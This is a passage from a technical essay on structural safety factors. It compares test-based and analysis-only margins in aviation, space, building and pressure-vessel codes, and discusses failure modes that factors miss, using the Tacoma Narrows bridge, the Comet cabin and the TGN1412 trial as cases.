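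Aviation authorities also allow alternatives to the methods in their guidance. EASA describes its method for validating load calculations in flight as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The FAA's guidance on proof of structure is optional too, but the agency can require more evidence or a design change if it learns that following the guidance would not produce a compliant structure.

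Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA writes special conditions when its existing standards are inadequate or inappropriate for an aircraft with a novel or unusual feature. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. Those standards had developed around metal fuselages, so when Boeing built the 787 with a carbon-fibre fuselage, the FAA required it to show that people on board would be as likely to survive a crash landing as in earlier wide-body airliners.

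Special conditions can later become ordinary rules. For years the FAA used them for airplanes whose control systems change the loads on the structure, for instance by moving the ailerons to relieve the wing in a gust. In 2024, after seeing the feature on many airplanes, it turned its case-by-case decisions into a general rule, 25.302 (eCFR). If such a system fails in flight, the safety factor for the rest of the flight depends on how likely that failure is. The full 1.5 applies to any failure more frequent than once in 1,000 flight hours.

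European building engineers have a more mathematical procedure in Annex D of EN 1990, on design assisted by testing. The engineer tests several specimens of the new column and calculates the average and standard deviation of their strength. The engineer then takes the column's strength as the average minus k times the standard deviation, where k is larger when there are fewer specimens. Suppose the printed columns carry 1,600 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 160 kN (10%). If the engineer has no prior knowledge of the variation, k is 3.37 for three specimens and 1.92 for ten. The strength is then about 1,060 kN after three tests and 1,290 kN after ten, before the engineer applies the usual partial factors.

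If earlier tests on similar columns have established the 10% scatter, k for three specimens is only 1.89 and the usable strength is about 1,300 kN. The earlier tests raise the usable strength as much as testing seven more specimens would. A truly new design has no similar columns to draw on, so it needs either more tests or more material.

### Hidden safety

Simple rules have to work for many buildings, so code writers tend to make them conservative. The resulting spare strength is called hidden safety because it does not appear in any stated factor. An engineer who replaces a simple rule with a more exact analysis can remove this hidden safety without noticing.

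Suppose the owner of the hall pays for a wind study. Engineers measure the wind at the site and test a scale model of the building in a wind tunnel. Multiplying out the average values that Teichgräber uses for the two methods gives a wind load from such a study of about half the Eurocode's. With 200 kN of wind instead of 400, the factored load on the column falls to 742.5 + 300 = 1,042.5 kN. The next smaller section, 180 mm wide, can carry 1,067 kN, so it passes with 16% less steel. The partial factors are still 1.35, 1.5 and 1.0, and on paper the column meets the same code as before.

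Whether the smaller column is less safe depends on two opposite effects. The exact analysis makes failure more likely by removing the Eurocode's tendency to overestimate wind. It also makes failure less likely by reducing the error for each building, so that fewer columns end up with far too little strength. Teichgräber calculated the net effect for a representative set of designs in several materials, replacing the parts of the wind formula one at a time and then all together.

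| Part of the wind formula replaced | Required strength, relative to Eurocode | Chance of failure, relative to Eurocode | Extra factor on wind to restore safety | Required strength with the extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure at the site | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape of the building | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Gust effects | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
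| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

With all four parts replaced, the required strength falls by 38% and failure becomes about four times as likely. An additional factor of 1.20 on the wind load restores the original chance of failure, and the designs still need 30% less strength than they did originally. Most of the saving is therefore real, because the exact method adds strength where a building needs it and removes it elsewhere. For the hall, the extra factor raises the load to 742.5 + 360 = 1,102.5 kN. The smaller column is too weak for that load, so the owner has to go back to the original one.

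The evidence behind the table is uneven. For wind pressure, Teichgräber checked the Eurocode against records from 265 German weather stations and found that the measured values averaged 0.82 of the code's, with a scatter of 36%. Under the distribution Teichgräber then assumes, the code's pressure would still be too low at nearly one site in five. For terrain and height, which account for the largest loss of safety in the table, Teichgräber found no data and relied on an earlier researcher's estimates. Teichgräber acknowledges that the results are sensitive to such assumptions, so the 1.20 is stronger evidence for needing some extra factor than for that exact value.

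The Eurocode's traffic loads contain even more hidden safety. Teichgräber designed 27 concrete motorway bridges twice, once with the standard loads and once with a simulation of 100 years of traffic based on measurements from three stretches of German motorway. The designs based on the simulation needed 29% less reinforcing steel on average, but their calculated chance of collapse was 6.8 orders of magnitude higher, typically around 1 in 10⁹ instead of around 1 in 10¹⁶. Both probabilities rest on assumed tails of probability distributions, so they aren't predictions, but the comparison shows that the standard loads provided much safety beyond the factor of 1.35 on traffic.

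An exact analysis carries less risk when engineers use it to check existing bridges than when they use it to design new ones. In a simplified calculation, Teichgräber assumed that traffic loads had grown by 30% since a set of bridges was built, and used the simulation to decide which could stay open. The 69% that passed had a lower average chance of failure than the Eurocode accepts for new bridges under the original traffic. When the simulation set the strength of new bridges instead, their chance of failure was about six times the accepted value. An old bridge that passes usually has spare strength because its designers used the cruder rule, while a new bridge gets only the strength that the simulation requires. Automated design search removes spare strength in the same way, as a later section describes.

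Strength formulas also contain hidden safety margins. In 1982 the engineer Maquoi proposed reducing the imperfection factor α smoothly as the steel gets stronger, multiplying it by (235 ÷ yield strength)^0.8. For the hall column, α would drop from 0.49 to 0.35 and the calculated strength would rise from 1,445 to about 1,580 kN. Code committees did not adopt the proposal, partly because it relied on few tests. Saufnay and colleagues have since pursued the idea using finite element simulations of more than 1,500 columns, after checking their model against physical tests from 1972.

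Under one proposed criterion, a buckling curve is suitable if the simulated strengths are, on average, at least equal to the curve's. This would save steel, and the simulated columns include two imperfections, a bow and locked-in stresses. But a curve that matches the average overestimates the strength of some simulated columns, and the divisor on strength would still be 1.0. A committee that adopted such a curve would have to check whether 1.0 was still enough.

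The revised Eurocodes include a part on finite element analysis, EN 1993-1-14, which was still a draft when Saufnay and colleagues wrote. It recommends a standard pattern of locked-in stresses for the computer model, which is the same for all grades of steel. An engineer who follows it cannot make a column look stronger by assuming that the mill produced unusually good steel, so the design keeps any caution built into the pattern. It loses the reserve that comes from sorting all columns into five curves, because the engineer no longer uses the curves. Teichgräber proposes that code writers or the developers of an advanced method work out an extra factor for it once, which every engineer who uses the method would then apply.

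## Extra margin in exchange for fewer tests

Annex D of EN 1990 lets an engineer count on more of a new column's strength as the number of tests goes up. Other codes set a fixed safety factor for a part that engineers test and a larger one for the same part if they only calculate its strength.

### Glass

NASA sets two ultimate safety factors for glass on robotic spacecraft, such as the lenses and mirrors of a science instrument, where a breakage would endanger nobody. The required factor is 3.0 if engineers proof-test the finished piece by loading it to 1.2 times its limit load before flight, and 5.0 if they rely on analysis alone.

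Suppose a flat glass plate 10 mm thick just meets the factor of 3.0 required with the test. Under a fixed load, the bending stress in a plate falls with the square of its thickness, so to meet the factor of 5.0 required without the test, the plate must be √(5 ÷ 3) = 1.29 times as thick. That makes it 12.9 mm thick and 29% heavier. If the load comes mainly from the plate's own mass as the rocket shakes it, the load also increases with thickness. The stress then falls only in proportion to the thickness, and the plate has to be 16.7 mm thick.

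The proof test addresses one failure mode, the growth of a small crack until the glass breaks. Glass always contains flaws from manufacture or handling, and moisture helps them grow. Its strength therefore depends on how long it has been under stress and in what environment, and NASA warns that published strengths almost never apply to NASA's own uses. Calculation can't show how deep the worst flaw in a particular plate is, but a plate that survives the proof test had no flaw deep enough to break it at that load. The test can itself make flaws grow, so NASA wants engineers to remove the load as quickly as possible.

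Extra margin cannot replace testing for every part. NASA requires proof tests for ceramics and for glass that holds pressure, whatever their safety factor, unless a project obtains a formal exception. Load-bearing straps and fabrics need a safety factor of 4.0 if their failure could kill someone or destroy the vehicle, and engineers must still test their strength.

The weight that a higher safety factor adds depends on the failure mode. NASA requires a proof test of every crew module for internal pressure. The module must also survive higher pressure outside than inside, which could make its walls buckle inwards. For this case the ultimate factor is 1.5, or 2.0 if engineers verify the module by analysis only. A plain cylinder's resistance to this kind of buckling rises with roughly the 2.5th to the third power of its wall thickness, so a wall 10 to 12% thicker is enough to raise the factor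 from 1.5 to 2.0. A rod in tension would need 33% more metal for the same increase.

### Prototype, protoflight and no test

NASA's standard practice for launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft is the prototype approach, which uses a separate test article. For satellites and science payloads, NASA also accepts the cheaper protoflight approach but requires the higher yield factor for metal parts. Carbon-fibre parts have no yield factor, so NASA instead raises their ultimate factor from 1.4 to 1.5 in regions of uniform material.

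NASA expects a larger safety factor for metal structures that are not tested, but it does not specify a number. A larger factor alone is not a sufficient reason to skip testing, so the project has to write its own criteria and justify them to a technical authority within the agency. The standard gives three examples of suitable criteria.

- The structure is simple, engineers have analysed every critical load condition, and they are confident about the size of every significant load. Ideally the forces in it follow from balance alone, however stiff the parts are. The pump bracket would struggle to meet this criterion, because the share of the load on its upper bolt depends on how much the wall flexes.
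- The structure closely resembles one that passed its tests, the calculations for that earlier structure matched the measurements, and the manufacturer has kept the same control over its processes.
- Engineers have tested the critical parts that are hard to analyse, and the model agreed with the results. For the bracket, this could mean loading only the bolted joint.

Only the simple structure needs no strength test of any structure of its kind. The other two depend on tests of an earlier structure or of the difficult parts, so "no-test" means only that the complete new article is not tested.

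A project can also ask to use a lower factor than the standard sets. NASA then requires a written risk assessment and treats any waiver as a one-time exception that later missions may not cite. *Structural Design Requirements and Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (Bernstein, 2011), written for crewed spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center, proposed a stricter condition but had not received final NASA approval. Under the draft, any substitute requirement must be "risk neutral", meaning it carries the same risk as the one it replaces. This condition is right in principle, but for an untested part an engineer can only show equal risk by estimating how wrong the analysis might be, which is the same guess about V_R that the reliability formula needs.

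### The European factors

ECSS does give numbers for metal parts verified by analysis alone. The table sets them beside the pairs from NASA.

| Part | Standard | Ultimate factor with test | Ultimate factor by analysis alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpressurised glass, robotic spacecraft | NASA | 3.0 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Crew module, higher pressure outside | NASA | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Metal part, prototype approach | NASA | 1.4 | Set by the project | – |
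| Metal part, satellite | ECSS | 1.25 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Metal part, crewed spacecraft at launch | ECSS | 1.4 | 2.0 | 43% |
| Glass, satellite | ECSS | 2.5 | 5.0 | 100% |

A satellite part that misses a test needs more extra strength than the table's factors alone would add. ECSS multiplies a satellite's limit load by 1.25, the factor for its qualification test, before it applies the safety factor. With a strength test and a mathematical model confirmed by tests, the pump bracket must hold 10 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 15.6 kN, and it passes because it breaks at 16.5 kN. Without a strength test, it must hold 10 × 1.25 × 2.0 = 25 kN. If no measurements have confirmed the model either, the model factor stays at its typical starting value of 1.2, and the bracket must hold 30 kN, nearly twice the load required of the tested bracket.

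Raising the factor from 1.25 to 2.0 multiplies the required strength by 1.6. Going by the table in the section on the reliability index, that would roughly keep β at 3.1 in the bracket example if skipping the test raised the scatter of strength, V_R, from 0.10 to about 0.32. This looks generous for an ordinary metal fitting, given that the National Bureau of Standards found a model error of only 6% for steel beams, but it may not be enough for a part whose load path the engineer has misunderstood.

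There is little sign that anyone derived the 2.0 from such a calculation. For satellites, ECSS uses the same number for metal, fibre-reinforced plastic, sandwich panels and buckling, although engineers predict some of these much better than others. The two standards agree on 5.0 for glass, but ECSS cites a NASA document for that figure, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. In several other cases, such as fibre-reinforced plastic parts on crewed spacecraft, ECSS gives no factor for analysis alone and notes that the space community has no commonly agreed value.

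With the fixed factor, unlike NASA's approach, a designer knows from the start how much extra margin is needed to skip a test. But the fixed factor is also easier to misuse. ECSS assumes that current methods can analyse the structure and that its design follows standard aerospace practice, and a designer who reads only the table could apply 2.0 to a part that meets neither condition.

### Weld seams and piles

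Designers of pressure vessels can make a similar trade, accepting extra margin in exchange for less inspection rather than fewer strength tests. A manufacturer usually makes a cylindrical vessel by rolling a steel plate into a tube and welding the edges together. The pressure inside pulls on this seam, and the weld may contain hidden voids or cracks that an X-ray can reveal.

The American pressure vessel code, published by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, deals with this through a number called the joint efficiency, E. Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, a manual for design software, lists the values as 1.00 if the manufacturer X-rays the full seam, 0.85 for spot checks and 0.70 for no X-rays. The minimum wall thickness t is

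t = PR ÷ (SE − 0.6P)

where P is the pressure, R the inside radius and S the allowable stress of the steel. For a vessel with a radius of 1,000 mm, a pressure of 2 MPa and an allowable stress of 138 MPa, the results are as follows.

| X-rays of the seam | E | Wall thickness | Steel per metre of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 14.6 mm | 726 kg |
| Spot | 0.85 | 17.2 mm | 857 kg |
| None | 0.70 | 21.0 mm | 1,045 kg |

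A buyer who skips the X-rays pays for about 320 kg of extra steel per metre. Almost all of it goes into plate whose strength was not in doubt, because the whole wall gets thicker to protect one line of weld. The trade can still make sense for a small vessel, where the extra steel costs less than a visit from an X-ray crew.

Hexagon describes joint efficiency, E, as a measure of the quality of inspection, although the name suggests the strength of the weld. Most uninspected welds are probably as strong as inspected ones, but a few are much weaker. An uninspected weld is given an E of 0.7, which makes the wall 43% thicker and compensates for a loss of up to 30% of the weld's strength. If a weld has lost half its strength, the remaining reserve in the allowable stress has to cover the rest. An X-ray would probably have found such a defect.

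Foundation engineers do the same with piles, the long columns that carry a building's weight down into firmer ground. A pile's strength is hard to calculate from borehole samples because it depends on the surrounding soil, which varies between sites. Eurocode 7 and the American bridge code, AASHTO, let the designer count on a larger share of the pile's strength if the contractor has load-tested piles on the site.

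### How a test compares with a larger factor

All these codes assume that enough extra strength can make up for not testing. Whether that is true depends mainly on how wrong the calculation might be, as a simplified version of the bracket example shows.

The engineer calculates that a typical bracket should hold 18 kN. Individual brackets vary by 10% around the true typical strength, and the largest load is typically 9 kN and varies by 20%, as before. The calculation may be wrong, so suppose the true typical strength is equally likely to be any of five evenly spaced values. If the error can reach 33%, for instance, the values are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 kN. The engineer can either make every bracket 25% stronger without a test, or load one bracket to 15 kN and drop the design if it breaks. The table gives the chance that a bracket fails in service.

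| Largest error in the calculation | No test, no extra strength | 25% more strength, no test | One test to 15 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.32% | 0.013% | 0.22% |
| 33% | 2.2% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 11% | 3.2% | 0.19% |

When the calculation is fairly accurate, the extra strength is far more useful than the test, which mostly confirms what the engineer already knew. The two are about equally useful when the calculation's error can reach 33%. When it can reach 50%, 1 bracket in 31 still fails with the extra strength, compared with about 1 in 500 with the test, because the test almost always catches the weakest designs. The example assumes that the test loads the bracket the same way the pump does.

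Erdem Acar, Amit Kale and Raphael Haftka, then at the University of Florida, made a more detailed comparison for passenger aircraft in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, using a simple model of failure in a representative structure. They calculated that a safety factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a chance of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material properties and a certification test, in which the manufacturer loads the structure to the required strength, reduced this to about 1 in 10 million. They found that the test improves safety by correcting the estimate of the model's error, and that it helps most when the safety factor is low and systematic error outweighs random variation. The bracket table also shows the effect of systematic error.

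Real airliners are safer still, with around a 1 in 100 million chance of structural failure per flight segment, according to *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006). The earlier paper suggests that the gap may come from redundant structure, which lets other parts take over when one breaks, and cautious assumptions about loads. That is plausible, but the accident record cannot confirm the model's estimate of how much each measure contributes, because every airliner in the record had all of them.

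Acar, Kale and Haftka (2007) ranked ways to make aircraft structures safer in *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety*. They modelled the static strength of a structure at one point, with a simple form of redundancy. Their model included errors in the calculated loads and stresses, the failure criterion and the geometry, along with random variation in loads, materials and dimensions. Certification testing improved safety more than an additional factor on the loads did, and reducing the errors improved it more than testing. Reducing the variation improved it even more, although they add that designers should then also raise the allowable strength. Redundancy helped most when the errors were small.

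Acar's doctoral dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, puts the ranking more strongly and finds that certification testing "cannot compete with even a small reduction in errors". A manufacturer can reduce errors with better analysis, or with small tests of material samples and structural details long before the full-scale test. On this finding, the best replacement for a missing certification test would be a more accurate calculation, and extra metal would be a much weaker substitute. Acar also warns that if the samples turn out stronger than predicted, designers should apply a more cautious reduction to the strength, because the surplus may come partly from material that happened to be strong.

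These rankings depend on the error sizes the researchers assumed. They often had only upper limits, so they treated every value up to the limit as equally likely, as the bracket example does. With smaller limits, the larger factor would look better. The 2007 paper also reports that the calculated chance of failure becomes more uncertain as safety measures are added. The figure of 1 in 10 million is therefore much less certain than the figure for the safety factor alone, and the ranking of the measures is more useful than the probabilities. The model covers static strength, so it is of little use for fatigue or flutter.

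Old test records give some idea of how large the errors used to be. *Reliability-Based Econometrics of Aerospace Structural Systems* (Thomas, 1974) cites studies in which 32 to 65% of full-scale test articles failed in some way below the predicted load. One of these, a 1955 thesis by Jablecki, covered a large number of major aircraft components, and roughly half broke below the strength the rules required. In the bracket example, 38% of designs fail the test even when the calculation can be wrong by 50%. By that measure the errors of the time were large, and tests were worth more than extra metal. Engineers now have finite element models and decades more measurements to check them against, so the same rates would be a poor guide to a conventional wing today, though they may be a better guide to a shape with no history.

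Thomas also treats the exchange as a question of cost. A designer can set the factor so high that errors in the analysis hardly matter, which saves the whole cost of testing but adds weight. Alternatively, a manufacturer can test several complete airframes, correct every weakness the tests reveal, and start from a much lower factor. Thomas's method considers four test options and any value of the factor, and picks the combination with the lowest expected cost, counting weight, tests and possible failures. He applied it to six assemblies of the Saturn V rocket and the Space Shuttle. He had no strength data for one option, so he asked engineers for their opinions by mail, after checking the approach on a case where he could compare the answers with real results. A single exchange rate suits some projects badly, because extra weight costs far more on a rocket than on a wall-mounted pump bracket,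 and testing a large structure at high temperature can cost ten times as much as testing it cold.

### What the extra strength pays for

In each of these codes, the larger factor makes up for uncertainty about a known failure mode. A flaw in the glass plate can grow into a crack, the crew module can buckle inward, a seam in the vessel can tear open, and the soil around the pile can give way sooner than the borehole samples suggest. Engineers know how each of these failures happens and can write a formula for it, so they can predict the effect of extra thickness or length.

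The ECSS factor of 2.0 for a metal part is less specific, because it applies to every failure mode that the engineer checks, but it doesn't protect against one the engineer has left out. Thomas reports Jablecki's finding that almost all the failures occurred at joints, fittings, cutouts and other places where load passes from one part to another. If an engineer checks a bracket's plate at a factor of 2.0 but forgets the weld, the plate is strong but the weld may not be. Loading a bracket to 15 kN in a laboratory breaks a weak weld whether or not anyone thought to calculate its strength.

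## Failure modes that a safety factor does not cover

A safety factor multiplies the load in a particular check. If a designer forgets to check a weld, or doesn't check for vibration, there is no load for the factor to multiply.

### A floor under the risk

Let p_u be the chance that the bracket fails in a mode that nobody checked and that extra strength doesn't influence. Let P_f(θ) be the chance that a bracket without that problem fails in a checked mode. P_f falls as θ, the ratio of typical strength to typical load, rises. The bracket survives only if it escapes both dangers, which has a probability of (1 − p_u) × (1 − P_f(θ)). The chance of failure is the remainder:

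P_total = p_u + (1 − p_u) × P_f(θ)

However large θ becomes, P_total can't fall below p_u. The table uses the bracket's earlier scatter, 10% for strength and 20% for load.

| θ | Chance of failure in a checked mode | Total if p_u is 1 in 10,000 | Total if p_u is 1 in 1,000 | Total if p_u is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.097% | 0.107% | 0.197% | 1.096% |
| 2.5 | 0.002% | 0.012% | 0.102% | 1.002% |
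| 3.0 | 0.00004% | 0.010% | 0.100% | 1.000% |

With p_u at 1 in 1,000, raising θ from 2 to 2.5 nearly halves the total. Raising it to 3 cuts the calculated chance of failure almost fifty-fold again but barely changes the total. With p_u at 1 in 100, even the first increase does little to reduce the total.

An engineer cannot calculate p_u from the drawings, because it depends on failure modes that the engineer has not identified. A service record can put an upper limit on it. If 3,000 identical brackets have served out their lives without a failure, the total chance of failure, which includes p_u, is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A new shape has no such record, but a realistic test can still reveal a problem that every bracket of the design shares.

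### What aerospace engineers leave out of the factor

Zipay and colleagues write that the ultimate factor for aircraft and spacecraft does not cover weak material, mistakes in the analysis, poor design practice or what manufacturers call process escapes. Poor design practice includes bad part geometry and the wrong choice of material. Process escapes include misdrilled holes, the wrong fasteners and missing components. If spare strength happens to save a part with one of these faults, they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

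The 1.5 safety factor must have absorbed some errors in engineers' calculations, even if nobody set aside a share of it for that purpose. Engineers in 1930 had cruder methods, and the airplanes whose safe record supported the factor flew with whatever errors those methods produced. This weakens the argument that the factor can't include an allowance for errors in computer models because it is older than digital computers and finite element analysis.

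The exclusions conflict with Hansson's broader list less than they seem to, because Hansson describes why engineers want a reserve, while Zipay and colleagues describe what a project may count on when it approves a part. A manager who accepts a misdrilled hole because "the factor covers it" has used up strength that the vehicle may later need in a gust.

The "no-test" factor of 2.0 is an example of how such reliance can spread. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers had to modify some Air Force payloads that had already passed tests to their ultimate loads, and they agreed that a factor of 2.0, shown by analysis, was enough to certify the modifications. According to Zipay and colleagues, the Shuttle and Space Station payload community then came to treat the factor as a de facto rule for untested structure in general. The original payloads had a low p_u because tests had already revealed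 most of their unexpected problems, but the structures to which the factor was later applied had no such tests. In its requirements, NASA's Constellation programme eventually rejected the idea that any "analysis-only" factor removes the need for testing.

### Tacoma Narrows

On 7 November 1940, the new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), the three engineers the federal government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered. Griggs (2022) reprints their conclusions.

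The steady push of the wind grows with the square of its speed. At 42 miles per hour it is about 4.5 pounds per square foot of surface facing the wind, and at 100 miles per hour it is 5.7 times as much. A bridge that could just withstand the steady push of a 100-mile-per-hour wind would therefore have had a safety factor of 5.7 against that push when it fell in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge at first rose and fell in waves, 38 times a minute, then began to twist 12 times a minute, until the roadway tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, attributes the collapse mainly to torsional flutter, though engineers still dispute the details. In flutter, the twisting of the deck changes the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushes the deck further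 in time with its own motion. The swings grow if the wind adds more energy on each swing than friction removes.

Strength hardly affects the growth of flutter in a bridge deck. In the simplest model, each swing is larger than the last by a fixed proportion, so a deck twice as strong lasts only until the motion doubles once more. In a real bridge the growth slows at large angles, and the Tacoma Narrows deck twisted for about an hour before most of the main span fell.

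The wind speed at which flutter begins depends on the deck's shape, weight, stiffness and damping. Doubling the static wind allowance for the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge and meeting it with stronger steel would not have changed that speed, since all structural steels are about equally stiff. Deeper girders would have raised it. The engineer Clark Eldridge had proposed a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, but the bridge was built to a cheaper design by Leon Moisseiff, with solid girders 8 feet deep. WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers think Eldridge's version would still be standing. Nobody can test that opinion, but the replacement bridge of 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep and is still in use. A larger static wind allowance would have protected the first bridge only if the designers had happened to meet it in a way that also raised the flutter speed, such as with deeper girders.

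Flutter was also not entirely new. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a survey of more than a century of suspension bridge failures and argued that engineers had forgotten the problem. The previous major failure had been in 1889. Engineers can thus fail to check for a mode that an earlier generation knew about, which makes a long list of current checks less reassuring.

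The agencies that paid for the bridge relied on its designers' reputation as another substitute for validation. The federal board considered them "entirely justified" in doing so. That judgment deserves some caution because Ammann, one of the board's three members, had worked extensively with Moisseiff, as Griggs notes.

Designers now check flutter directly. According to *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, a bridge must perform adequately against steady wind drag, flutter, and the shaking caused by gusts. WSDOT says that bridges built with US federal money must have wind-tunnel analysis of their preliminary design. These requirements moved flutter out of p_u, which a larger safety factor on static wind could not have done.

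### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, flew twice as high as other airliners of its day, so its cabin had to hold a larger pressure difference. British requirements called for a cabin strong enough to hold 2 P, where P is the working pressure, and a test to 1⅓ P. To make the cabin safe, De Havilland exceeded both requirements, designing it to 2½ P and testing sections of it to 2 P.

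The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that those tests were partly meant to deal with fatigue. De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested the wings for it. For the cabin, the company and the British airworthiness authority believed that surviving 2 P undamaged showed enough static margin to prevent fatigue failure at P. Fairbairn's iron beam had shown 90 years earlier that strength under a single load is a poor predictor of life under repeated loads.

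In 1953 de Havilland tested the Comet cabin's resistance to fatigue by repeatedly pressurising its front section to normal working pressure. The section lasted about 18,000 cycles, against a target life of 10,000 flights. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after roughly 1,000 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board, and another was lost near Naples in April. Government researchers then put a third Comet in a water tank and simulated further flights. Its cabin burst after a total of 3,057 real and simulated flights.

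The researchers estimated that the stress at the edge of a window corner was about 43,000 pounds per square inch (psi) at the working pressure. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin. The two figures are consistent because averaging hides the peak stress, which is where fatigue cracks start.

If stress had risen in proportion to pressure, the corner should have reached 86,000 psi in the test to 2 P. The alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi, but the cabin survived because the metal at the corner stretched permanently and passed load to the metal around it. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back and compressed the stretched metal. On each later flight, the cabin pressure had to overcome this compression before it could put the corner in tension.

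For a rough estimate, suppose the alloy stretches permanently at 50,000 psi and never carries more than that. A test to 2 P leaves the corner with 86,000 − 50,000 = 36,000 psi of compression, so its tension at the working pressure is only 43,000 − 36,000 = 7,000 psi. After a test to 1⅓ P, the highest pressure the Comet in the tank had experienced, the tension is still about 36,000 psi. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true difference was smaller, but in the same direction.

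The overpressure test had therefore probably lengthened the life of the one specimen de Havilland used to measure fatigue. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation calls this at least a partial explanation but admits there is no direct proof. A stiff bulkhead at the end of the test section, close to the windows, may also have changed the stresses. The company's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the specimen's life, but thought 18,000 cycles was a large enough margin to allow for this.

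The extra static strength helped, since a thicker skin has lower stresses and a longer fatigue life. British officials suggested in 1953 that window frames and riveted joints might need a design pressure of 3 P to survive 15,000 loadings. But only a fatigue test can show how many flights a structure with a given static factor will survive. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, British rules soon required such a test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

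### The first dose of TGN1412

Drug researchers use a form of safety factor to choose the first human dose. They find a dose that does no harm in animals and divide it by a large number. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Attarwala reports in *TGN1412 From Discovery to Disaster* that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals, and that all six volunteers developed life-threatening conditions. They were in intensive care within hours, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007).

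That December, an official expert group reported that the animal and laboratory studies had met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans" (Science|Business, *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*). Researchers had relied on dividing a dose that was harmless in animals by 500, but the animals had not had the immune reaction that harmed the volunteers.

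A large enough safety factor would have worked here, unlike at the Tacoma bridge, because a small enough dose of any drug is harmless. But the animal results did not show whether the factor should be 500 or 500,000, and the dose turned out to be close to the one that provokes the strongest response in human cells. A safety factor applied to the wrong starting point can be very large and still provide no protection.

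Regulators responded by changing the starting point for high-risk drugs to the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level. According to MedPath, a drug-information site, researchers using this approach estimate the smallest dose that should have any effect in humans and start from there, instead of from the largest dose that seemed harmless in animals. The approach still depends on a laboratory test in which human cells show the relevant reaction. A team of 20 researchers needed six months to build one for TGN1412.

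### Conservatism that makes things worse

The formula for P_total assumes that p_u stays constant as θ grows, but extra strength can raise p_u, as it does in a vibrating version of the pump bracket.

Suppose the pump turns 50 times a second, and its 10 kN pull consists of a steady 9 kN plus 1 kN of shaking. With the pump on it, the bracket naturally vibrates 30 times a second. Because the pump shakes it much faster than that, the bracket carries only about 0.6 kN of the shaking. A cautious reviewer then asks for a safety factor of 3 instead of 1.5, which means doubling the plate's bending strength. That takes 41% more thickness, which makes the plate 2.8 times as stiff and raises the bracket's natural frequency to about 50 vibrations a second, the same as the pump's. With light damping of 2%, the 1 kN of shaking now puts about 23 kN on the bracket.

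The stronger bracket can hold 33 kN, and the load on it now swings up to 32 kN and back 50 times a second. It would reach a million cycles in under six hours, but it would probably break from fatigue long before that. A static check would miss this because the peak load is still below the bracket's static strength.

Extra stiffness can do similar harm in an earthquake, when all the columns on one storey have to bend sideways by about the same distance. The force needed to bend a column by a given distance is inversely proportional to the cube of its free height, so a solid wall built against the lower half of one column makes that column eight times as stiff. The column then takes up to eight times as much force as each of its neighbours but is no stronger than before, so it can be the first to fail.

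Stiffening a whole building can also overload the parts that nobody strengthened. If engineers double the stiffness of a frame that sways once a second, it sways about 1.4 times as fast. For buildings like this, design rules commonly increase the earthquake force in the same proportion, by 41%. The frame may be strong enough to carry the extra force, but a foundation that had a margin of 0.25 under the old force now has a margin of −0.12.

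Thickness has a similar effect on hot parts. For example, a steel boiler tube might have an inside radius of 25 mm, an internal pressure of 10 MPa and a heat flow of 200 kilowatts per square metre through its wall. The pressure stress is roughly the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, so a thicker wall reduces it. But a thicker wall also has a larger temperature difference across it, which raises the thermal stress because the cool side restrains the hot side from expanding. At 5 mm, the pressure stress is about 50 MPa and the thermal stress about 38 MPa, a total of 88 MPa. At 10 mm, they are 25 and 76 MPa, a total of 101 MPa. Doubling the wall thickness to double the safety factor on pressure therefore increases the total stress, which the tube undergoes every time the boiler starts and stops.

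In all these cases, the material an engineer adds to increase one kind of resistance also changes another quantity, such as a frequency, a share of the load or a temperature difference. The engineer can catch the problem by repeating every check with the added material, including those the original design passed easily.

### When extra strength does absorb a surprise

Safety factors sometimes save structures from events their designers never considered. Zipay and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 that rolled into a spiral dive over Michigan in 1979. It fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded its airframe's speed limit, yet landed with substantial damage and only minor injuries. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP lost an engine over the Pacific, and its disoriented crew let it fall 30,000 feet. The people on board experienced up to 5 g.

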